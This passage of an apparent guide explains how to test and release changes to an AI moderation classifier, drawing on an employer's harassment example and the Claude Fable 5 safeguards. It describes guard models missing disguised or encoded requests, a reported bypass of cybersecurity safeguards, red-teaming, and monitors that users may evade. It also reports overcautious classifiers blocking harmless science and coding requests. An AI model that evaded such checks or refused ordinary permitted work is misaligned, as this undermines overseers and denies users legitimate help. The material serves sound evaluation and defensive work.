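Past decisions are another source of unwritten rules. TSPA's *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success* notes that companies sometimes train classifiers on moderators' enforcement decisions. If the moderators follow an informal norm, the classifier can learn it, and a test that uses their decisions as reference labels will mark the classifier correct when it applies that norm. O'Herlihy and Català found that in about 6% of cases the model and the moderator agreed on a decision that no rule supported,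 according to the auditing model.

To prevent this, the employer can require labellers to cite a sentence of the definition for every training label near the boundary. If a labeller can't find one, the person responsible for the rule either adds one to the definition or removes the example.

### Who owns each change

HR should be responsible for the definition because it decides what employees may do. Engineers should be responsible for the training process, the choice of model and the software. Engineers can also collect and generate examples for labeling, but HR should approve the labels for borderline examples, since these determine the rule that a trained classifier enforces.

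HR should also decide how many wrong flags it will accept to catch one more case of harassment, and engineers can then find the matching threshold. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* likewise treats the balance between errors as a choice about values, which its method does not settle.

On its transparency site, Meta describes a similar division of work. It reviews enforcement problems weekly and chooses a fix based on the cause. If its published policy doesn't cover a harmful type of content, it works with outside experts to rewrite the policy. If an internal list of slurs is incomplete, it updates the list and trains its reviewers. If its classifiers fail to interpret an image and its caption together, it invests in machine learning.

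A prompt can end up with neither group responsible for it. *Policy-to-Prompt*, a blog post by the moderation software company Logora, argues that policy teams write for trained reviewers and engineers write prompts, but almost nobody is responsible for turning the policies into prompts. Logora has a commercial interest in saying so, but the risk is real. An engineer who shortens the employer's definition to save tokens could delete the sentence about quoted insults without knowing that HR had argued over it for a week. HR should therefore approve the exact text that the classifier receives, and an engineer should confirm that the classifier follows it.

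## How is a change tested on labelled examples?

The employer can test a new definition or a retrained classifier on conversations whose correct labels are already known before using it on users' messages. The choice of conversations largely determines which mistakes the test can find.

### What goes into the test set

The employer needs a random sample of traffic because nothing else shows how often the classifier errs in ordinary use. But 1,000 random conversations would contain only about nine cases of harassment, and perhaps no complaint about a manager. It therefore has to sample flagged traffic more heavily and add difficult conversations. A set of 2,000 could look like this:

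| Part | Conversations | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| Traffic, half of which the current classifier flagged | 1,000 | Estimate error rates in ordinary use |
| Boundary cases | 250 | Check the exact line the definition draws |
| Past errors | 150 | Catch old mistakes that return |
| Acceptable look-alikes | 250 | Find false flags on words such as "threat" |
| Other languages | 200 | Find errors that don't occur in English |
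| Disguised violations | 150 | Find missed threats in role-plays, codes or complaints |

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that specialists label for the image-sharing platform. The set oversamples rare content and edge cases. A model estimates how similar each candidate for addition is to the existing items, and the specialists label mostly the dissimilar ones.

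Difficult items take longer to label. Annotators had no disagreements about the safe posts in Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky test set, but they had 120 about "near-moderated" posts and 163 about moderated ones. Most of the disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats, which are close to the employer's subject.

The disguises should include some that were not in the classifier's training data. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models, partly on requests encoded with methods such as a Caesar cipher. Two state-of-the-art guards had F1 scores of only 39% and 15% on the reasoning that language models wrote in response. The employer should start with jokes and role-play, because employees are more likely to hide a threat in these than in a cipher.

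### Keeping the test set separate

The employer's new definition quotes the complaint about Karen Holt and calls it acceptable. If the classifier now passes that complaint, it may only be repeating the label given in the definition. The employer must therefore keep examples quoted in the definition out of the test set, along with every conversation that prompted an edit or was used in training. The same applies to translations, paraphrases and other messages about the same incident. It is safest to separate the test material from the rest by incident before writing the definition or training the classifier.

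Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) did something similar at Amazon's AWS AI Labs in *AgentPolicyForge*. They trained a guard to check whether an AI agent's next action, such as a bank transfer, complies with a written policy. The training data came from 698 simulated scenarios and the test data from 254 others. They also searched for wording that appeared in both sets and found one policy clause but no requests.

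A test set also becomes less useful each time someone edits the definition in response to its results. Tian and colleagues let engineers change a prompt, run it on the expert-labelled set and repeat until it reaches a target. This is quick, but the engineers may gradually fit the prompt to those items. The team adds new items with each release and checks performance on them separately, which should expose some of this overfitting. The employer can use one collection for daily work and save the 2,000 conversations for versions that are ready for release.

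A high score on familiar prompts can greatly overstate how well a classifier handles new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The new prompts were also subtler, so familiarity may explain only part of the gap.

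### When the correct answers change too

After a definition change, the employer needs two labels for each conversation in the test set, one under the old definition and one under the new. It can find the conversations whose labels differ without rereading all 2,000. In *Case as Judge*, moderators search for keywords and similar cases to find the cases a policy revision may affect, and relabel only those. Chakrabarti and colleagues labelled the same material under two versions of a policy and manually reviewed only the mismatches. The employer could do this with its two definitions, but if the labelling model makes the same mistake under both, no mismatch appears, so someone should also read a random sample of the matches.

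The employer then scores both classifiers against both sets of labels. Suppose the new definition changes the correct verdict on 60 of the 2,000 conversations, all of them complaints whose label changes from "harassment" to "acceptable". The table shows the number of errors.

| | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old classifier | 65 | 95 |
| New classifier | 117 | 77 |

Under the new rules, the old classifier makes 95 errors and the new one makes 77, so the new one is better at what the employer now wants. Scoring each classifier only by the rules in force at the time makes the new one look worse, because the old one made 65 errors under the old rules. That method can also make a new version look better than it is. If the employer had edited the definition to match what the old classifier already did, the number of errors would have fallen without any verdict changing.

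The four results also show where the improvement comes from. Let $r$ be the number of errors that the new classifier removes among the 60 relabelled complaints, and $u$ the number it adds among the other 1,940 conversations. Under the new labels, errors change by $u-r$. Under the old labels they change by $u+r$, because every relabelled complaint has the opposite correct answer:

$$u-r=77-95=-18,\qquad u+r=117-65=52$$

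So $r=35$ and $u=17$. The new classifier follows the changed rule much better, but it makes 17 more errors on conversations where the rule did not change.

Tian and colleagues also have specialists relabel the test set after a policy change, and they chart how many items move from one label to another. They then score every system only against the new labels, which can miss a regression. In the employer's example, accuracy under the new labels rises from 95.25% to 96.15% even though the classifier has become worse at applying the unchanged rules. Tian and colleagues consider the overall score sufficient because they expect it to be lower for a system that got worse on rules still in force.

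If the old definition was too vague to label a complaint reliably, the employer should leave that complaint out of this calculation and score it only under the new definition.

### Corrected and spoiled verdicts

Under the new labels, the new classifier makes 18 fewer errors than the old one because it corrects 40 of the old errors and makes 22 new ones on items the old classifier got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such new errors "negative flips".

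McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, estimates how easily chance could produce such a split. It uses only the 62 conversations on which one version is right and the other wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of these would be as likely to be a correction as a spoiled verdict, like heads or tails. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(40-22)^2}{40+22}\approx 5.2$$

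Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). A common variant, used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 4.7 and p ≈ 0.03. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) instead calculates the exact coin-toss probability when fewer than 25 verdicts change.

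The new classifier is therefore probably more accurate on this mix of conversations. But separating the relabelled complaints from the rest changes the picture:

| Conversations | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct verdict changed (60) | 36 | 1 |
| Correct verdict unchanged (1,940) | 4 | 21 |

In the second row, the same formula gives 11.6 and a p below 0.001, this time in favour of the old classifier.

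McNemar's test also gives a missed threat and a false flag the same weight, so someone still has to read the 22 verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it. Suppose 14 are threats worded as complaints, which the new version misses, and the other eight are harmless messages that it flags. Readers can then apply the new definition to the 14 threats to find out whether the definition is badly worded or the classifier is misapplying it.

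### From the test set to ordinary traffic

Flagged conversations make up half of the 1,000 traffic conversations in the test set, a far larger share than in real traffic. The current classifier flags 17,110 of the employer's 1,000,000 daily conversations, so each of the 500 flagged conversations in the sample stands for about 34, and each of the 500 that it passed stands for about 1,966. To estimate rates for all traffic, the employer multiplies each result by this number, called its weight. The boundary cases and other hand-picked conversations have no known weight, so the employer should report their results separately.

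Reweighting can make an estimate very unstable. Suppose readers find 210 cases of harassment among the flagged conversations and one among the others. The current classifier would then catch an estimated 7,186 cases per day and miss 1,966, for a recall of 79%. If the sample contained no missed cases, estimated recall would be 100%, and if it contained two, estimated recall would be 65%.

The weights also affect the comparison between versions. Even if all 40 corrections were in the flagged traffic sample, they would represent only about 1,370 conversations a day. One new false flag among the 500 conversations that the old version passed would represent more conversations than that.

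The employer should therefore give every rate a confidence interval, a range of plausible true values. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. When a sample contains no errors, the "rule of three" gives a quick upper limit. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

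A classifier that catches all 300 threats in a test could still miss up to about 1% of such threats. If only 60 of the 300 are in Polish, it could miss up to 5% of Polish threats. Each limit is 3 divided by the number of threats tested. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the side effects of medical treatments, recommends this rule for samples of more than 30.

These calculations assume that the items are independent, but ten paraphrases of one complaint contain much less information than ten separate complaints. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with all their paraphrases, and recalculating the result each time. The spread of these results gives the interval. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, notes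 that allowing for repeated samples of the same item can more than triple the standard error.

### A published comparison of two versions

Shang and colleagues counted corrected and new errors in this way for two versions of their guard. In each round of training, a language model used a list of attack strategies to write requests that might lead an agent to break the policy. The list stayed at 18 strategies for one version and grew to 25 for the other, as the researchers added strategies that passed a check. Both versions then judged the same test episodes, each with a request and the agent's proposed actions.

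| Test episodes | Errors, fixed list | Errors, growing list | Corrected | New |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating, familiar kinds of scenario (535) | 58 | 44 | 15 | 1 |
| Acceptable, familiar kinds of scenario (535) | 36 | 40 | 1 | 5 |
| Violating, unfamiliar kinds (152) | 14 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Acceptable, unfamiliar kinds (152) | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |

The totals in the last row are equal, but four verdicts changed. Both versions had the same policies, so one set of labels was enough.

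Shang and colleagues resampled whole scenarios 20,000 times because episodes from the same scenario resemble each other. For violations in familiar kinds of scenario, the interval for the change in the miss rate was −4.17 to −1.21 percentage points. Resampling single episodes gave almost the same range, and removing any one scenario made little difference, so the improvement did not depend on a few unusual scenarios. The interval for wrongly blocked episodes was 0.00 to 1.69 points, so it is unclear whether the growing list caused more false blocks.

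The improvement depends on what counts as blocking. In 13 of the 15 corrected cases, the fixed-list version marked the action for verification and the growing-list version blocked it. When Shang and colleagues counted every such mark as a block, the growing list lost its advantage. They had set the blocking rule before the evaluation, so they didn't choose it based on the results.

The test is also easier than the employer's would be, because Shang and colleagues kept only cases that a program could decide and a human reviewer approved. This excludes most of the borderline cases that people might disagree about. They also trained each version only once.

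### Changes that the edit did not cause

The new classifier corrected or spoiled 62 verdicts, which is 3.1% of the test set. Some classifiers change that many verdicts without any edit. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a model judged each of 774 inputs eight times. It gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. At that rate, about 46 of the employer's 2,000 verdicts would differ from the classifier's usual verdict in any one run. Verdicts on computer code in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) varied much more, with the most common verdict appearing only about 81% of the time across ten runs.

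Even if a model always chooses its most probable next word, its responses may still differ between runs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that at most 1% of long responses were identical in two such runs. The likely cause is that processing requests in different groups changes how numbers are rounded, which can change one word and everything after it.

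If a guard model answers with a fixed word, the tester can compare its scores for "safe" and "unsafe" directly, as *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) does. This removes the random choice of words, but the tester has to read the scores where the verdict appears. One guard in that study printed two line breaks before its verdict, so reading the scores too early made it appear to block nothing when it actually blocked almost everything.

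The employer can measure this variation by running the old classifier twice and counting the verdicts that change. For a definition change, it should also try a placebo edit, which changes the text but not the rule. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that adding irrelevant details to a policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed 2.5–10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. The employer should therefore keep version numbers in its records and out of the text the classifier reads.

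Retrained classifiers also vary with the random seed, as Shire and Kim's detector did. The seed determines, for example, the order of the training examples. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained the language model RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks. On one set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed very close to 85%, but on average two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. At that rate, about 100 of the employer's verdicts would change between runs on the same data.

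Sometimes a whole run fails, as in *Persuasion Index* (2026), where one of ten runs on a dataset produced no true positives. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 from three training runs that differed only in the seed. They had spent weeks comparing training data whose effects were all smaller than the spread between these scores. They estimated that reliably detecting even their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per version. Their models answer questions in Greek, so the figures may not apply to classifiers.

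If the classifier is small, the employer can train five copies on the old data and five on the new, then check whether most of the new copies make the same corrections. It should use its everyday test collection to choose which copy to release. If it chose the copy with the best score on the final test set, that score would overstate the copy's performance.

### Public tests of over-refusal

Several public tests measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using prompts that look dangerous but aren't. The best known is XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024), which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026). One of its questions is about how not to "bomb" a test at school. OR-Bench is larger. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes its harder subset of about 1,000 prompts and a separate set of toxic prompts.

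Good guard models now make so few mistakes on XSTest that it is hard to compare them. Islam and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 4.00% for their model, or ten of the 250 safe prompts. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 2% to 7%, so a classifier with five false flags (2%) might not really be better.

A high false-positive rate on such a test doesn't imply a high rate in ordinary use. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that various defences consistently caused more over-refusal on XSTest than on prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of ordinary conversations. A low rate doesn't show that a classifier works, because one that flags nothing has no false positives. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures over-refusal together with compliance with harmful requests.

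These tests also mostly score each prompt by itself, as *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out, so they can't show whether a paraphrase would change the verdict. The employer can check this by writing several versions of each complaint. Public tests are still useful as a quick warning. If false flags on XSTest jump from 4% to 15% after an edit about complaints, the classifier is making more mistakes outside the intended category.

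### Side effects on other categories

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* gives an extreme example of why every category needs testing after retraining. Fine-tuning on harmless, general instructions reduced Granite Guardian's refusals of harmful prompts from 85% to 0% and WildGuard's from 35% to 5%. This is weak evidence about ordinary retraining, because the test had only 20 harmful prompts and the new examples did not train the guards to classify anything. All of Granite Guardian's answers became ambiguous, so it may have stopped producing usable verdicts. Even a short test of each category would catch a failure this severe.

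Testing many categories, languages and departments creates false alarms. If the employer tests 20 groups that haven't changed and treats p < 0.05 as an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction, which *Signs of Struggle* (2025) applies to several McNemar tests, divides the limit by the number of comparisons. With 20 groups, an alarm would require p < 0.0025. This is a sensible standard for claiming an improvement, but it also makes real harm harder to detect. The employer should therefore treat a weaker result as a reason to read the spoiled verdicts and test new conversations from that group.

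### Setting release limits in advance

The employer should write down limits for each kind of error and each important group before it sees the results. Otherwise it will be tempted to excuse whatever it finds.

When a change is tested against a single combined target, a gain in recall can hide too large a rise in false positives. Tian and colleagues give the example of requiring a prompt to beat one non-expert reviewer by 5% on "informedness", which is recall minus the false-positive rate, so a one-point rise in the false-positive rate cancels a one-point gain in recall. On their adult-content test set, one Gemini 2.5 Pro prompt had recall 22.5 percentage points higher than a single reviewer's, but its false-positive rate was 47.7 points higher. That prompt would fail a separate limit on false positives, however high its recall was.

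Training can also limit negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that trains a new model under a ceiling, which can be zero, on these flips. The employer can use such ceilings as release limits without changing how it trains.

For its new classifier, the employer might have set these limits:

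| Group | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Complaints that the new definition allows (60) | At most 12 flagged | 10 |
| Openly worded threats (300) | None missed | 0 |
| Threats worded as complaints (100) | At most 2 newly missed | 14 |
| Other acceptable conversations (1,200) | At most 10 newly flagged | 7 |
| Conversations in other languages (200) | At most 3 newly spoiled | 2 |

The groups can overlap, but each needs enough conversations to show whether its limit has been met. Two misses in 100 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 7%. Finding no significant difference between the versions doesn't rule out a real decline, because a test of a small group will often fail to detect one. If the employer needs assurance that a rate has risen by less than 3 percentage points, the whole confidence interval for the increase has to lie below 3.

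The new classifier fails the test because of the 14 threats it missed, even though its overall accuracy is better. The employer can use those threats to revise the definition or the training data, but it has to replace them in the test set with new ones before testing the next version.

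## How is a change tested on real traffic before it takes effect?

Suppose the employer revises its definition to close the loophole for threats worded as complaints, and the new version of the classifier passes the test on labelled examples. That test had only 2,000 conversations, half of them picked by hand, while employees have a million a day. Before the new version blocks anyone, the employer can run it on stored conversations and then on live ones without acting on the results. It can then let the new version block conversations for a small group of employees.

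### Replaying stored conversations

In a replay, the new version of the classifier runs on stored conversations, and a program lists the verdicts that differ from the old version's. Users don't notice the test, which can cover weeks of traffic in a few hours of computing. The employer can also choose which conversations to replay, such as those from the week after annual appraisals, when complaints about managers probably peak.

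*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco tests updates to its guardrails on stored prompts. Cisco's fastest kind of update is a signature, a rule that matches patterns in text. Engineers scan every prompt in the company's database with the old and new sets of signatures and inspect the differences. They then rescan a large collection of prompts with the complete guardrail. The trained models haven't changed, so the program reuses their stored scores, which makes the scan fast and saves compute. The employer could test a new threshold just as efficiently. A new definition or a retrained classifier can change every score, so the classifier has to judge every conversation again.

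Privacy limits what an operator can replay. Cisco has customers' prompts only where the customers allow it, and otherwise measures changes in the flag rate on synthetic or previously captured prompts. Anthropic keeps all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. It promises to log every time a person reads the data and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. An employer that stores complaints about named managers would need similar rules, and employees may complain less if they know their complaints are stored.

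The old classifier also affected what the stored conversations contain. If it blocked the complaint about Karen Holt at the first message, the assistant never wrote the letter to HR. A replay can show that the new version passes the first message, but not whether it would flag the letter.

### The shadow run

In a shadow run, both versions classify the same live conversations, but only the old version's results take effect. The new version receives everything the live system supplies, including files and memory that the employer may not have stored. The employer can also measure how long the new version takes when traffic is heavy.

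At Cisco, engineers first compare a new model with the current version on a selected set of prompts. Threat analysts and the model's owners review the differences, and signatures correct any systematic errors. The new model then goes through a shadow run, after which customers move to it gradually. The whole process takes days to weeks.

An unexpectedly high flag rate in a shadow run can justify holding back a release. Cunningham and colleagues write that refusals and the computing power they needed limited where the first Constitutional Classifiers could run, although the refusal rate was only 0.38%.

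If a definition-reading classifier costs 1 cent per decision, shadowing all the employer's traffic adds $10,000 a day. Shadowing every tenth conversation adds only $1,000 but misses more of the rare harms. Suppose one conversation in 500,000 contains a threat to kill a colleague. The employer can expect two a day, and the chance that a full day's traffic contains none is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. The chance that a tenth of that traffic contains none is 82%.

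Users can't react to the new version's verdicts during a shadow run because they never see them. The old version still blocks an employee's complaint that the new version would pass, and nobody tries to get around the new version because it isn't blocking anything.

### Labelling only the verdicts that changed

Suppose the employer shadows all 1,000,000 conversations for a day and the two versions disagree on 3,000. To find out which version makes fewer errors, it only needs to label conversations from these 3,000. Let $S$ be the number of errors that both versions make, $C$ the number that only the old one makes, and $N$ the number that only the new one makes. The difference in errors is

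$$(S+N)-(S+C)=N-C$$

Errors that the old and new classifiers share cancel out in the comparison. Every other error is among the 3,000 changed verdicts, because two yes-or-no verdicts differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong. A random sample of 300 conversations from the whole day would contain about one changed verdict, so the employer would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 300.

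The employer labels 300 of the 3,000, taking 150 from each direction of change because a proportional sample would include only 60 from the smaller group. The last two columns show the results scaled up to the whole day.

| Change | Conversations | Labelled harassing | Labelled acceptable | Estimated harassing | Estimated acceptable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old flags, new passes | 2,400 | 12 | 138 | 192 | 2,208 |
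| Old passes, new flags | 600 | 60 | 90 | 240 | 360 |

The new version removes about 2,208 false flags and adds about 360, so the daily total falls from 9,910 to roughly 8,060. That improvement is far larger than the sampling error.

The effect on missed harassment is less clear. The new version misses an estimated 192 cases that the old one caught and catches 240 that the old one missed. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 110 to 320 and 195 to 290, respectively, so the new version may well miss more harassment overall. The employer should label more conversations from the first row. It should also read the 12 harassing ones to check whether they are threats worded as complaints, which would mean the loophole is still open.

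These 300 labels don't measure errors that both versions make. The employer's old classifier makes 11,710 errors a day and the new one corrects about 2,450 of them, which leaves about 9,260 shared errors. Including the errors that only it makes, the new version makes about 9,800 a day, and 94% of them are outside the 3,000 conversations.

Shared false flags are easy to find. Both versions flag 14,710 conversations, and about half of these flags are wrong, so labeling 100 of them would turn up about 50 errors. Shared misses are much harder to find, because there are only about 1,560 among the 982,290 conversations that both versions pass. Labeling 1,000 of those conversations would turn up one or two.

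A different search may find some of them. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the Chinese security company Sangfor looks for kinds of harm that its guardrail has never been trained on. A program converts each conversation $x$ into an embedding $\phi(x)$ and measures its average distance from the ten most similar training examples:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'}\left(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\right)$$

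The method keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples do when each example is measured against the rest of the training data. It then groups similar conversations, and people review any group of at least 30. In practice, Sangfor learns of such gaps mainly from its customers. The method is also poorly suited to the employer's loophole, because a threat worded as a complaint closely resembles the complaints in the training data.

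### Releasing the new version in stages

In a staged release, the new version's verdicts take effect for a small share of users, and the operator increases the share if nothing goes wrong. The employer could start with 1% of its staff. It should assign versions by employee rather than by conversation, so that nobody gets different verdicts from one hour to the next.

Employees can now react to the new version, so the employer can compare how often those on each version appeal, reword a message or give up after a block. But like the errors people report, these reactions mostly concern false flags.

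One per cent of the traffic is 10,000 conversations a day. The shadow run's estimates suggest these will include about 30 changed verdicts and two newly missed cases of harassment. A fault that blocks a whole department will be obvious at this stage, but a slightly higher miss rate won't be.

Cisco never changes a guardrail version after releasing it. It runs the new version alongside the old one and moves customers over, so it can move them back immediately. Swanda and colleagues justify this caution by citing security vendors' updates that broke customers' systems, including CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024. They don't report how many bad releases their procedure has stopped.

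Sangfor works much faster. According to Ming and colleagues, its guardrail adapts to a new threat in 16–24 hours with about two hours of human work, where the manual process took 40–90 hours. In two months, the automated system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. This cycle is too short for a shadow run of several days. Going without one may be sensible when attackers are already exploiting a gap, but the employer's exemption for complaints can be delayed a week for a shadow run.

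### Version records and reversal

The employer can reverse a change only if it knows exactly what made up the old version. The record for each version should identify the definition, the training data, the model's parameters and the threshold, and the employer should restore all of them together. Restoring the old model but keeping the new threshold creates a third version that nobody has tested.

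The record should also include the settings around the classifier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant only for internal use turned off blocking and logging for contractors' conversations with Claude. Anthropic had no record of the flags, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams. Recording the settings is not enough if nobody checks them, so the employer should also send an obvious test threat through the live system every day and confirm that it appears in the log.

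Cisco tags each release of its signatures with a unique identifier and keeps earlier versions ready in every environment. The employer should also decide before the release what will trigger a reversal. It could choose these conditions:

- The flag rate, which the shadow run predicts will be 1.53%, falls outside 1.2–1.9% over a full day.
- HR upholds twice as many appeals per employee as it does among staff on the old version.
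- An openly worded threat gets through that the old version would have flagged.
- The daily test threat gets through or doesn't appear in the log.

One named person should be able to reverse the release without calling a meeting. The old version won't always be an acceptable replacement. If the law on immigration threats changed on 1 March, for example, February's classifier would apply the old rule. A model that reads the definition could again judge the affected messages until an acceptable classifier is ready.

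### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

This is the share of sessions with a flag, correct or not, averaged over all subjects. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and the classifier flagged every one of them, the average would still be under 5%. A journalist set off the classifier by asking "What is protein?", and IlSoftware.it reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered it with standard cancer terminology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* cites outside tests in which the safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level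 science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Anthropic had planned to weaken answers to requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. It dropped the plan after a day of criticism, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". Users can't report a false flag that they can't see, so hiding the intervention would have removed one of the main ways to find errors after a release. But visible flags also help attackers. Anthropic warned on its developer account, ClaudeDevs, that keeping the visible safeguards robust would mean more false positives for a while (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*).

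Anthropic has since announced several corrections to the classifiers, with varying detail about what it changed.

| Date in 2026 | Intended or reported effect | What Anthropic said it did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Fewer flags on harmless biology and cybersecurity requests | "Tuning" the classifiers, helped by users' reports |
| 30 June | Over 99% of attempts with one reported bypass blocked, but more false flags in routine coding | Trained a new cybersecurity classifier |
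| 7 August | About 85% fewer switches to another model over biology | Rewrote the definition, made new training data from it and retrained |

In the two June announcements, Anthropic didn't specify whether it had changed the definition, the training data or the threshold. The journalist got a normal answer about protein a day after the flag, but that doesn't reveal the cause either. In the August announcement, Anthropic said it had changed the definition and the training data, but didn't mention the threshold.

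The second correction came after Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It called this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

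For the August change, Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the rewritten constitution. It also checked that the retrained classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate. The 85% could therefore include some requests the classifier should still have caught. If it includes none, at least 85% of the earlier biology flags were for requests Anthropic is now willing to let Fable 5 answer.

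After restoring access to Fable 5 on 1 July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifier should and should not block, which helps outsiders tell an error from an intended block. According to Anthropic, a flag on debugging or secure coding is probably a false positive. A flag on scanning publicly accessible systems may be intended, because the company still often blocks that category of activity as a precaution.

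*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which measures the error rate with harmless academic questions, warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model. An outsider who repeats the test a month later may be testing a different classifier under the same model name. Some restrictions have lasted into later versions. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that the system still sends many biology and cybersecurity queries to weaker models, and invites affected professionals to apply for adjusted safeguards.

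### Checks from outside the classifier

Comparing an old classifier with a new one can't reveal what both miss, but a separate detector might. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude write a short safety assessment of a conversation immediately after replying. The user doesn't see the assessment, and it doesn't block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the assessment runs on a large portion of Claude's traffic. It records the kind of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused.

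On Fable 5, the self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The reported false-positive rate was 1%. If that is the share of harmless conversations it flags, it would wrongly flag 10,000 in every million, so reviewers would need the priority labels to decide which flagged conversations to read first.

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so harmful conversations that both miss don't lower it. Claude is also judging a conversation it has just taken part in, so a user who misled it about the purpose of a request may have skewed the assessment too. Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harm when users try to evade it. Still, the employer could use a similar check to look for harassment that both versions of the classifier miss, by reading the conversations that both pass but the assistant's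 own assessment flags. These should contain far more harassment than a random sample.

Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the system to test it, can find misses that haven't yet occurred in ordinary traffic. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic used an automated attacker and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. The automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short cybersecurity task and could start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted it better than Anthropic's earlier generally available models. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen an attack succeed on more complex, realistic ones.

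Participants in the bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside red-teaming organisations didn't find one for long tasks either, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. The bounty participants were looking for one technique that works on many tasks, while the program attacked one short task at a time, so these results don't show whether people or programs are better at finding weaknesses.

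The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported within days of the launch was much narrower than a universal jailbreak, so it didn't contradict the bounty's result, but it shows why testing has to continue after release. Anthropic runs a standing bounty partly for that reason. The employer could run the same automated attacks on every new version, so the results are comparable, and pay staff a small reward for new ways to get a threat past the classifier. Each successful attack would go into the labelled test set for the next version.
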